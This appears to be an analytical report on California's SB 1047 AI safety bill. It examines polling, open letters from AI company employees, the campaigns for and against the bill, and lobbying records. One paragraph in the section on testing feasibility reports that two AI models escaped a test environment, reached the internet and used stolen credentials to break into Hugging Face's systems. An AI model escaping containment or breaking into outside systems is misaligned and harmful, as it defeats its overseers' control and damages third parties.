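Later researchers asked about laws that did not exist. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the invented "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer gave one when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. The Washington Post repeated the test nationally in 1995, and 43 percent took a position. When interviewers added that either President Clinton or the Republicans in Congress wanted repeal, just over half took a position.

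Despite these experiments, some answers about an unfamiliar bill can still be informative. Schuman and Presser asked about real but obscure bills and found that people who knew nothing about them guessed the subject from the title, then answered from their general outlook, such as their trust in government. Respondents to the SB 1047 polls had much more than a title to work from. Two thirds of Binder's sample already distrusted AI companies on safety, and they could apply that distrust to the mandatory safety tests the poll described. Their answers were therefore fair evidence of how they generally felt about the kind of rule described, but weaker evidence of a settled view on SB 1047. The share of "not sure" answers in AIPI's July survey jumped when the questions turned from the bill to how legislators should vote on it, which fits this reading.

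### How much chance could explain

Only some of the polls' margins of error account for weighting. For those that do, solving margin = 98/√*n* for *n* gives the effective sample size. This is (98/5.2)², or about 355, for AIPI's 1,000 interviews in July, and 784 for its 1,018 in September.

The design effect is the number of interviews divided by the effective sample size, and it is the factor by which weighting has increased the variance. It was about 2.8 for AIPI's July poll, which is high, and 1.3 for its September poll. YouGov reported that the weights in its poll for Economic Security Project Action had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so the design effect was 1 + 0.37², or 1.14.

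The margins of error for Binder, Bold Decision and the university poll do not account for weighting. Neither does the 2.6-point margin that USC (2024) gave for the 1,416 voters in the university team's January wave. Binder and Bold Decision did not describe any weighting, so it is unclear whether their true margins are wider than stated.

Polls by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a non-partisan research organisation, give a guide to how much wider the margins might be. In September, PPIC's *Californians and Their Government* (2024) had a margin of 3.7 points for 1,071 likely voters after weighting. The simple formula gives 3.0. PPIC (2024) gave the same 3.7 points for 1,137 likely voters in October. The September figures imply a design effect of about 1.5. If it applied to the other three polls, their margins would be as follows.

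| Poll | Stated margin | Margin with PPIC's design effect |
|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | ±3.5 | ±4.3 |
| Bold Decision | ±3.1 | ±3.8 |
| University poll | ±2.4 | ±3.0 |

Sampling error does not explain the 49-point gap between Binder and Bold Decision. The margin on that difference is under 6 points, even with the wider figures. Bold Decision's 18-point lead for the opponents is also larger than its margin, which would be just under 9 points with AIPI's high July design effect. Sampling error matters more for the small differences among the favourable polls. The 5 points between the university poll and AIPI's September poll are about as much as sampling alone could produce.

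### The questions both sides wrote

The strongest evidence on opinion about the bill is the September poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account of the fight over the bill, called this an "adversarial collaboration", a term from psychology for a study that researchers who disagree design together before they know the results. Each side has a reason to remove the other's loaded phrases, and neither can easily dismiss the result by blaming the wording.

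One limit of the method is that Ball worked on the questions but not on recruiting respondents, whom AIPI drew from its usual kind of web panels. AIPI also wrote the press release and led with the most favourable of the main results, 62 to 25 percent for the bill.

The opponents' arguments won more agreement in September, after an opponent helped to write them. In each of AIPI's polls in July and early August, 16 percent of people agreed more with the opponents' arguments than with the supporters'. In September 28 percent did. The earlier version had the opponents accusing people of fear-mongering, while the September version had them arguing that the bill could concentrate power in the industry and that legislators should deal with current harms first. Much of the 12-point increase probably came from the better arguments, although the samples and the bill had also changed. In September,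 54 percent still sided with the supporters.

The item that named people and groups on each side produced the closest result, 48 to 33. The supporters it listed included Musk, the majority of the legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Service Employees International Union in California. The opponents included Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organisations, and AI startups and investors. In the AI Policy Institute figures, support on this item was 18 points lower than on the main question among Democrats, but only 6 points lower among Republicans. Pelosi's and Breed's names are a likely reason for the larger drop among Democrats, who were the bill's largest group of supporters.

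Supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1 on the main question, 1.9 to 1 on the question about arguments and 1.5 to 1 on the question about endorsers. The 15-point lead on the endorsers question has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the lead is real. Whether support on that question was above or below half is less certain, because the 48 percent figure has a margin of error of 3.5 points.

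### Whether support would have survived a campaign

SB 1047 was never going to a popular vote, so nobody ran the kind of television campaign that companies run against ballot measures. Those campaigns are still the best record of how spending affects loosely held opinions on policy. Polls on ballot measures are easier to compare because their wording comes from an official label. In autumn 2024, for example, the Berkeley IGS Poll (2024) used "RAISES MINIMUM WAGE. INITIATIVE STATUTE" for Proposition 32.

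Proposition 37, a 2012 measure to require labels on genetically modified food, began in a position much like SB 1047's. A September poll for USC and the Los Angeles Times found 61 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Food and seed companies spent about $46 million to defeat it, roughly five times what its supporters had. In late October the same pollsters found 44 percent in favour and 42 percent against, and in November 51 percent of voters rejected it. Proposition 29, a tobacco tax on the June 2012 ballot, also lost its early lead. PPIC found likely voters in favour by 67 to 30 percent in March and 53 to 42 percent in May, and the measure lost by less than one point.

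Among people who took a side, support for these measures fell about 20 points between the early poll and the vote. The same drop from the 71 percent in the jointly written poll would leave SB 1047 at about 50 percent.

That projection is too pessimistic as a general forecast, because both cases are famous for their collapses in support. Tobacco companies spent about $70 million against Proposition 56, another tobacco tax, in 2016, and it passed with 64 percent. Its supporters had about three times as much money as the 2012 campaign. Academic studies also disagree. David Magleby, in *Direct Legislation* (1984), identified a recurring pattern of measures losing their early majorities. Elisabeth Gerber argued in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups are much better at defeating measures than at passing their own. But Thomas Stratmann (2006) found that supporters' television advertising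 on California propositions moved votes at least as much as opponents' did.

Respondents in the September poll heard some of the arguments a campaign would have made, and the bill kept its lead. But they heard each argument once, alongside a reply. Voters in a real campaign hear the better-funded side repeatedly, and people who remain undecided often vote no. If every undecided respondent on the endorsers question had voted no, the bill would have lost 52 to 48.

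### How much support the polls can establish

The best estimate is that 57 to 62 percent of likely California voters supported the bill in September 2024 when it was described fairly, and 15 to 25 percent opposed it. The lower figure in each range comes from the university poll, which gave no arguments and left more people undecided. Allowing for sampling error, support was between the mid-fifties and the mid-sixties.

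After voters heard a competent version of the opponents' case, support was about 48 to 54 percent, still well ahead of opposition. A long, well-funded campaign could have made support and opposition equal. The 77 and 78 percent figures measure support for mandatory safety testing when nobody argues against it, and the 28 percent figure measures support for the bill after people hear only its opponents.

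## The letter from employees of the AI companies

On 9 September 2024, the day SB 1047 reached Newsom's office, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies published a statement asking him to sign it. Unlike most of the people who answered the polls, they had direct knowledge of how these companies build and test their models.

In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, the employees said that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards.

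### Who signed

Counts of the signatories differ slightly. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gave 113 and Axios gave "around 120". On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). People probably kept signing after the first count. The sponsors also left out the word "former", which implied that more of the signatories were current employees than actually were.

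The best-known signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who had left Google in 2023. The sponsors also listed him among the bill's academic supporters. Jan Leike, who also signed, had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, before he moved to Anthropic in May 2024. Other signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

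The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, counted 37 current employees of companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. They made up about a third of the 113 signatories. The rest were former employees, staff of companies that had not opposed the bill, and people who signed anonymously. According to Tech.co, the 37 did not include the anonymous signatories, so the number of current employees who disagreed with their company may have been somewhat higher.

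Keele and the Anthropic signatories risked less, because Musk supported the bill and Anthropic had already told Newsom that the amended version's benefits likely outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2024).

### The August letter from two former OpenAI employees

Two of the signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, had already written to Newsom in a separate letter. Both had resigned from OpenAI, where Saunders worked on the technical staff and Kokotajlo on the policy staff. On 22 August, a day after the press reported that OpenAI opposed the bill, they sent *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) to the governor and the leaders of both houses. They wrote that they had left because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against SB 1047.

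Part of their case was about OpenAI's conduct. They wrote that the company had released GPT-4 in India too early, in breach of its own safety procedures, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also cited the departure of prominent safety researchers. These claims bear more on how far the public should rely on a company's voluntary promises than on whether SB 1047 was well drafted.

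The rest of the letter answered OpenAI's objections to the bill:

- OpenAI wanted federal rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that Congress had shown it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that a federal law could override California's if one ever came.
- OpenAI warned that developers might leave the state. They replied that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever the company was based, and that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and stayed.
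- On the burden of compliance, they argued that OpenAI and other developers had already accepted most of the requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. In their view the main change was that companies would have to show the public they were keeping those commitments, and would answer for it if they did not.

The point about voluntary commitments was their strongest, although it understated what the bill added, such as compulsory annual audits by outsiders.

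In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends. In its own letter to Wiener, OpenAI had supported the intent of some provisions, especially the focus on safe development, but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of national security and competition with other countries. Someone can hold that view in good faith and still favour regulation, so the two men's evidence did not fully support their charge of bad faith. But the spokesperson's reply, as reported, did not address their specific claims about the company's conduct.

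Saunders and Kokotajlo, writing about the bill as former insiders, also said that a developer's employees would be the first to know if it was doing something seriously unsafe. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter protesting that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Six of the 13 withheld their names, The Hill reported.

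SB 1047's whistleblower protections would have covered only disclosures to government officials. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised that limit because it let companies keep legitimate secrets. It also meant that the protections would not have covered a public statement like the one of 9 September, whose signatories would have had to rely on other law even if the bill had been in force.

### Thirty-seven employees out of how many?

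The 37 signatories were a tiny part of the companies' workforce. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, according to press reports in September 2024, so its 15 signatories were about 0.9 percent of its staff. The best guide to Google DeepMind's size is a TIME article from that August, which reported that nearly 200 employees, about 5 percent of the staff, had signed a different letter urging the company to drop military contracts. That implies a staff of around 4,000, so the 19 who supported SB 1047 were about 0.5 percent. Meta had about 71,000 employees, most of whom did not work on AI, so a percentage for its three signatories would mean little.

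These shares are too small to show that most staff supported the bill. For a majority at OpenAI to have supported it, about 56 colleagues would have had to agree but not sign for every one who signed. That is possible, because most people never sign open letters, but the list is not evidence of it. By contrast, a letter from November 2023 did show majority opinion at OpenAI, where more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a demand that the board resign and bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed.

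The number of signatures could be misleading in either direction. Fear of retaliation probably kept it down. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. It changed this only after Vox reported it and a public outcry followed, and current employees saw that happen a few months before the letter. The military contracts letter at DeepMind also drew about ten times as many signatures as the SB 1047 statement. That letter was internal, so signing it was less exposed, though its subject may also have mattered more to staff.

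The way signatures were gathered probably increased their number. Most of the well-known researchers who signed came from safety teams, where people already worried about catastrophic risk and often knew one another. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees, one who had worked on policy, one on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and one on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). An organiser who starts from such a network can quickly find a large share of the sympathetic staff but very few of the others.

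The number of signatures therefore cannot be used to estimate staff opinion. The signatures do show that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not speak for all their employees when they opposed the bill. A handful would have been enough to show this, so the low percentages and the recruitment methods do not weaken the conclusion.

### Employees who asked for a veto

Some employees publicly opposed the bill. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, had 228 entries when its organisers last updated the list in mid-September. Most signatories were startup founders, investors, academics and think tank staff. At least four people appear twice, so at most 224 people signed.

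Five of them gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer. Three worked at Meta, one was a software engineer at Google, and the fifth was Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, but as a professor at New York University.

| Company | Signed for the bill | Signed for a veto |
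|---|---|---|
| Google (for the bill, DeepMind only) | 19 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 3, or 4 with LeCun |

The 37 to 5 margin does not mean that employees favoured the bill by seven to one. Staff who opposed it had little reason to write to Newsom, because their companies' lobbyists were already doing so. Also, the statement of 9 September was for people who had worked at AI companies, while anyone could add a name to the veto letter through a form on its website. The veto letter is still evidence that people with technical knowledge of AI disagreed about the bill, and the two lists had the same number of signatories from Meta.

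### The tech workers in AIPI's July poll

The only survey figures that might represent technical workers came from the AI Policy Institute's July poll of Californians. In its release, the institute highlighted that 64 percent of respondents who worked in the tech industry supported SB 1047 and 17 percent opposed it. The same proportion wanted Newsom to sign it. The institute's executive director, Daniel Colson, cited "tech workers" as part of a "decisive public mandate".

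AIPI did not publish the number of tech workers in its sample, but its results allow an estimate. For example, 71 percent of tech workers, 51 percent of everyone else and 53 percent of all respondents supported the proposal for a new Frontier Model Division. If tech workers made up a share *x* of the weighted sample, then 71*x* + 51(1 − *x*) = 53, and *x* is 0.1. This answer is rough because the published percentages are rounded. Using all the questions narrows the range to between 8 and 14 percent, or about 110 of the 1,000 respondents.

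The sample of tech workers was too small for precise figures. If weighting reduced its precision as much as it reduced that of the whole July sample, its effective sample size was about 39 and its margin of error about 16 points. The tech workers polled favored the bill by 47 points, a lead too large to be chance, but true support among tech workers could have been anywhere from about half to nearly four fifths.

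The release's error on mandatory testing was larger for tech workers than for voters as a whole. It gave tech workers' support as 70 percent, which is the figure for the question on emergency shutdown. In the full results, 60 percent of tech workers supported mandatory testing and 23 percent opposed it, compared with 68 percent and 9 percent of people who did not work in tech. Tech workers may therefore have been more sceptical of the requirement that the employees' letter defended, though with so few respondents the difference could be chance.

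AIPI also did not publish a definition of working in tech. In California the phrase could cover a programmer at a bank, a salesperson at a software company or a technician who repairs laptops. Very few of the 110 respondents, and perhaps none, can have worked for a frontier AI company. The poll suggests that workers in the wider industry did not share the hostility of the industry's trade associations to the bill. Like the letter, it does not show what AI company staff as a whole thought, because nobody surveyed the staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta about the bill.

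### Was testing feasible?

The letter is most valuable as testimony from people who knew how companies tested their models, and that value does not depend on how many colleagues agreed. The 37 signers also had something to lose, both in their careers and, for many, through shares in companies that opposed the bill. Some people who signed the veto letter suspected the bill's supporters of seeking profit or trying to shut out competitors, but that is hard to believe of employees who contradicted their own employer.

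Other evidence supports their claim that testing was feasible, because the companies were already doing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for testing their models for dangerous capabilities before the letter appeared. On 12 September, three days after the letter, OpenAI released o1-preview with a report on such tests, in which it rated the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium", higher than for its earlier models. Anthropic had also told Newsom that the amended bill "presents a feasible compliance burden", a phrase that Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted.

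Tests of AI models are easier to run than to interpret. A test can show that a model gives useful help with a weapon, but a model that gives no such help in the test might still do so when someone prompts it differently or trains it further. Several signatories of *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* made similar objections. Eric Auld of Together AI, which runs openly available models for customers, wrote that the right safety standards were not yet known and probably differed by application. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that a legal duty of reasonable care would lead every company to copy the others' practices, because matching them would be the safest defence in court.

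The employees' statement did not answer these objections. Engineers and researchers are qualified to say that a company can run a test, but they have no special expertise in how courts would apply a standard of care. Whether testing was also "appropriate" was partly a political judgement.

The employees' claim that severe risks might come soon is hard to check because they gave no date or probability, but later events have made it look more reasonable. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This cyberattack on an outside company came less than two years after the employees wrote, though it did not hit critical infrastructure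 such as a power grid and came nowhere near the scale of harm that SB 1047 addressed.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" did differently

That breach was part of the background to "Pacing the Frontier", a much larger statement by AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

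The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the public list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324. The best-known signatories in 2024 had mostly been researchers and former employees, but in 2026 they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leike and Olah signed both times. xAI, whose head of legal had signed in 2024, was the one large developer conspicuously missing, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

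OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Even so, most of their employees did not sign it. Mowshowitz reproduced a calculation by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signed for SB 1047, September 2024 | Signed "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 0.9% | 3.3% |
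| Google DeepMind | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The comparison is rough because the 2026 counts include anonymous signatories and Google's includes people outside DeepMind. But the share of OpenAI employees who signed rose less than fourfold from a statement the company opposed to one it endorsed. Low signing rates are evidently normal for these letters, so the 0.9 percent signing rate in 2024 is poor evidence that the other 99.1 percent disagreed.

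The 2026 list also helps explain the anonymous signatures of 2024. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 (nearly a quarter) withheld their names, although some may have signed before the companies announced their support. Fear of an employer is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for signing anonymously. Some people may not want strangers to find their names on a political statement.

The two groups also asked for very different things. SB 1047 would have put enforceable duties on the signatories' own employers within months. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the U.S. government to prepare for a decision that might come later, and imposed nothing on any company. OpenAI had said in 2024 that rules for frontier models should be made at the federal level, so it could endorse this request without changing its position on state laws.

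The Decoder noted that the letter's cautious wording attracted people who disagreed about much else. One signatory was Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and helped AIPI write its September 2024 poll. By 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI development would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. His signature is a reason not to assume that all 1,134 signatories would have supported SB 1047.

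## The campaigns for and against the bill

The employees' statement was one of many appeals to Newsom that summer, and most of the others asked for a veto. More than 150 companies, trade groups, investors, officials and individuals opposed the bill on the record. They outnumbered its supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate tally cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The tally shows how widely the opponents recruited, but it doesn't measure their influence because it counts Google and a two-person startup equally.

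### How the opposition built up

Investors ran the most visible early campaign. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that manages about $42 billion, launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The site claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, organised a letter from founders warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their products.

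Wiener wrote to both firms on 1 July and called the jail claim "categorically false". The draft's criminal penalty applied to lying to the state, not to failing to predict misuse. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz kept warning of criminal liability without mentioning this limit. In its reply to Wiener on 2 August, the firm called his intentions "laudable" but said that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

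The large developers were more guarded at first. An Assembly committee's summary of positions that summer listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed outright. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly. OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist only that spring, according to KQED.

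Trade groups wrote to the governor in the last two weeks of August. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent on 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work. On 28 August, eight organisations, including the Bay Area Council, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, signed a joint letter, described in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group unconnected to the U.S. or California Chamber of Commerce.

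Both a16z and Y Combinator also hired lobbyists who knew Newsom. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that a16z had hired Jason Kinney to seek a veto. Kinney's firm once advertised that he had advised Newsom for "nearly 14 years". It removed the line in 2020, days after the press revealed that Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant during the pandemic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020). Y Combinator had never formally lobbied in California before, and the Prospect reported that its lobbyist also had close ties to the governor. No public record shows what either lobbyist told him.

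### Democrats against a Democrat's bill

On 15 August, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill, eight Democratic members of Congress from California sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised the letter, and Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna signed next. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley. Pelosi issued her own statement against the bill the next day. The Prospect found no earlier case in her decades in Congress of her opposing a state bill by a fellow Democrat. London Breed, the mayor of Wiener's city, also opposed the bill.

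The Prospect reported that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill, counting only each member's 20 largest contributors. Nearly $1 million of that came from Google and its employees. It also reported that Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million in stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

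These figures cannot show why any of the four opposed the bill. The donation totals cover whole careers and include gifts from individual employees, many of them constituents. A member representing Silicon Valley would have reason to listen to its largest employers even without donations.

The Democrats' statements probably helped the campaign against the bill more than another company letter would have, because a veto would no longer look like a Democratic governor siding with business against his own party. Business groups began citing the statements at once. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that it shared many of Lofgren's and Khanna's concerns, and Chamber of Progress mentioned Pelosi and the congressional delegation when it announced the joint letter.

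### The case for a veto

The best argument against SB 1047 was that it might discourage large companies from publishing models that researchers and startups rely on. Few universities or startups can afford to train a leading model, and many build on models whose weights large companies have published for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, other people can modify the model and may strip out its safeguards, and the original developer cannot recall it. SB 1047 would have required that developer to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm that later modifications might make possible. A cautious company might therefore have decided not to publish its next model, and researchers and startups could not have built on it, even though the $100 million threshold exempted them from the bill's duties.

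Several academics who signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, the open letter to Newsom, made versions of this argument. Joseph Gonzalez of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that open models were essential to AI research, including research on safety. Surya Ganguli of Stanford compared them to the open software behind the internet and asked Newsom to regulate uses of AI instead.

Nine signatories described themselves as professors. Some also had business interests, including Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, who had co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building on open models. Three people from a16z and its cryptocurrency arm signed too. But several students also signed, and the argument holds just as well for a doctoral student who owns no shares.

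A second, weaker version of the open-model argument was that the bill would require developers to be able to shut down every modified copy of a model, including copies on strangers' computers. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include IBM and Meta, made this objection to an early draft in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Wiener replied that the bill had never required this, and he amended it to say so more clearly. An analysis for the California State Assembly assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Opponents continued to make the shutdown claim after the amendment.

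Critics also objected to regulating models at all. They argued that a general-purpose model can write a school essay or help with a cyberattack, so the law should target the person who uses it to do harm. Chamber of Progress and its allies added that the catastrophes the bill aimed to prevent were "theoretical" but the cost of complying was certain. The U.S. Chamber warned about the effect on small businesses, and said nearly a third of those in California already used AI. Most of those businesses buy or adapt AI tools and would have had no duties under the bill, so the warning depends on the argument that large companies would stop publishing models.

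Academics who supported the bill answered its opponents' main points in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Bin Yu and Hany Farid, all from Berkeley like Gonzalez. They argued that punishing misuse does little to stop an attacker who has no regard for the law, so developers must bear some responsibility. They accepted that the bill might make companies hesitate before releasing a model, but said "this would not be a bad thing" if it made companies justify the release.

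The two groups of academics agreed more than their slogans suggest, since both expected the bill to discourage some open releases. They disagreed on two questions for which nobody had good data in 2024: how soon an openly released model could help someone cause mass casualties, and how much research and competition was worth giving up to reduce that chance.

The supporters' letter also made the bill sound narrower than it was. It said developers would be liable for damages only if a model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, but under the bill the Attorney General could sue over any breach.

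### The supporters' campaign

On 7 August the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence, left developers to assess their own risks, and did not make them liable for a catastrophe that they had taken reasonable care to prevent. Lessig's signature was useful because he had founded Creative Commons, which promotes the free sharing of creative work, so it was hard to dismiss him as hostile to openness.

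They also answered the warning that companies would leave California by arguing that the bill would apply wherever a developer was based, a point Saunders and Kokotajlo made later that month. This argument works well for the largest developers but less well for investors deciding where to base a new company.

Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. He called it "a tough call" and said that California should "probably" pass it (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). His company xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover. Musk was also linked to the bill's sponsors through xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped to write SB 1047. Hendrycks wrote in Time that he and Musk had discussed the bill a few days earlier.

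In September the campaign for the bill widened beyond the technology industry. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in support, and the California council of the Service Employees International Union, which represents health and public sector workers, also backed the bill. More than 100 people from the entertainment industry signed an open letter, including the director J.J. Abrams and the actors Jane Fonda and Mark Ruffalo. Supporters also circulated petitions and urged the public to phone the governor's office, but there appears to be no independent count of the calls.

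The three sponsors relied on philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety, the research group behind one of them, had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Economic Security California is part of the Economic Security Project, which Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder, helped to start. Encode Justice received support from Omidyar Network, set up by the founder of eBay. Much of this money paid for research and other work, and no public account shows how much went towards SB 1047.

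Opponents suspected that some supporters also stood to profit, because Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety services. The suspicion was reasonable until he announced in July that he was giving up his stake, but it never applied to most people who signed the supporters' letters.

### Anthropic's change of position

In July Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted the law to focus on penalties after a disaster, with less state supervision beforehand, and opposed the new Frontier Model Division. The August amendments met some of its requests, including the removal of the division. But developers still had duties before any harm occurred, and the Attorney General could still sue to enforce them.

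Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the day OpenAI's opposition became public. The company described the bill as "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, added that the company was not certain of this and still had concerns about some provisions, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

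Even so, the letter weakened the opponents' claim that the bill was unworkable, because it came from a company that would have had to comply. It also made Anthropic unusual, since most AI companies the bill would have covered had "major reservations", according to CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Despite this disagreement, letters from trade associations could make the industry look more united than it was. In the summer, Transformer found that every major AI company it checked, including Anthropic, was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a group that was. A company is not responsible for every position its association takes, and Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions.

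*California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) describes Wiener's amendments as a response to advice from industry. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the main business groups continued to oppose the bill after the amendments, which is a reason to doubt that they opposed it only because of details in the early draft.

### What the lobbying filings show

California requires organisations that hire lobbyists to report their spending every quarter. Claims that technology companies spent millions of dollars to defeat SB 1047 often rely on these reports. But employers report their total lobbying costs and list the bills they worked on, without giving the amount spent on each (CalMatters, 2024), so the reports can't support a figure for any single bill.

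Lobbying totals can be misleading. Google reported about $10.7 million for July to September 2024, more than any other organisation, but $7 million of that went to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both groups used the money largely for advertising against two bills that would have made technology platforms pay for journalism. That leaves less than $1 million for the rest of Google's lobbying, which covered more than 30 bills. Wiener said that Google's effort against SB 1047 inside the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and had taken place more online, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024).

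Lobbying firms' reports give more detail because they list payments from each client. The examples below come from filings collected in California Target Book's *SB 892* (2024). They cover only reports that also mention SB 892, a separate bill on the state's purchases of AI systems, so they leave out other payments connected with SB 1047.

| Client | Lobbying firm | Quarter of 2024 | Payment | Bills listed |
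|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pinnacle Advocacy | July–September | $34,500 | 6 |
| IBM | Kahn, Soares & Conway | July–September | $28,000 | 3 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | California Advisors | July–September | $15,000 | 5 |
| Meta | Fernandez Jensen Kimmelshue | January–March | $48,000 | 24 |
| Chamber of Progress | Leah Barros | January–March | $30,000 | 13 |

The five payments total $155,500. If each client had divided its payment equally among the bills, about $22,000 would have gone to SB 1047. The actual division is unknown, but the sums are small for companies of this size. IBM's entry is the most specific, reporting that its lobbyists approached the legislature about three bills and the governor's office only about SB 1047.

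The unions also spent heavily. SEIU reported spending nearly $3.4 million in 2024, across hundreds of bills, according to CalMatters (2025). As with Google, the share that went to SB 1047 is unknown. CalMatters gives no totals for the three sponsors, for a16z or for Y Combinator, so its figures don't show which side spent more on the bill.

The records have other gaps:

- Firms' reports leave out the wages of lobbyists whom companies employ directly, as Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $550 million* points out.
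- A payment from a company to a trade group can appear twice, once when the company pays and again when the group spends the money. This inflates the statewide total of $540 million for 2024.
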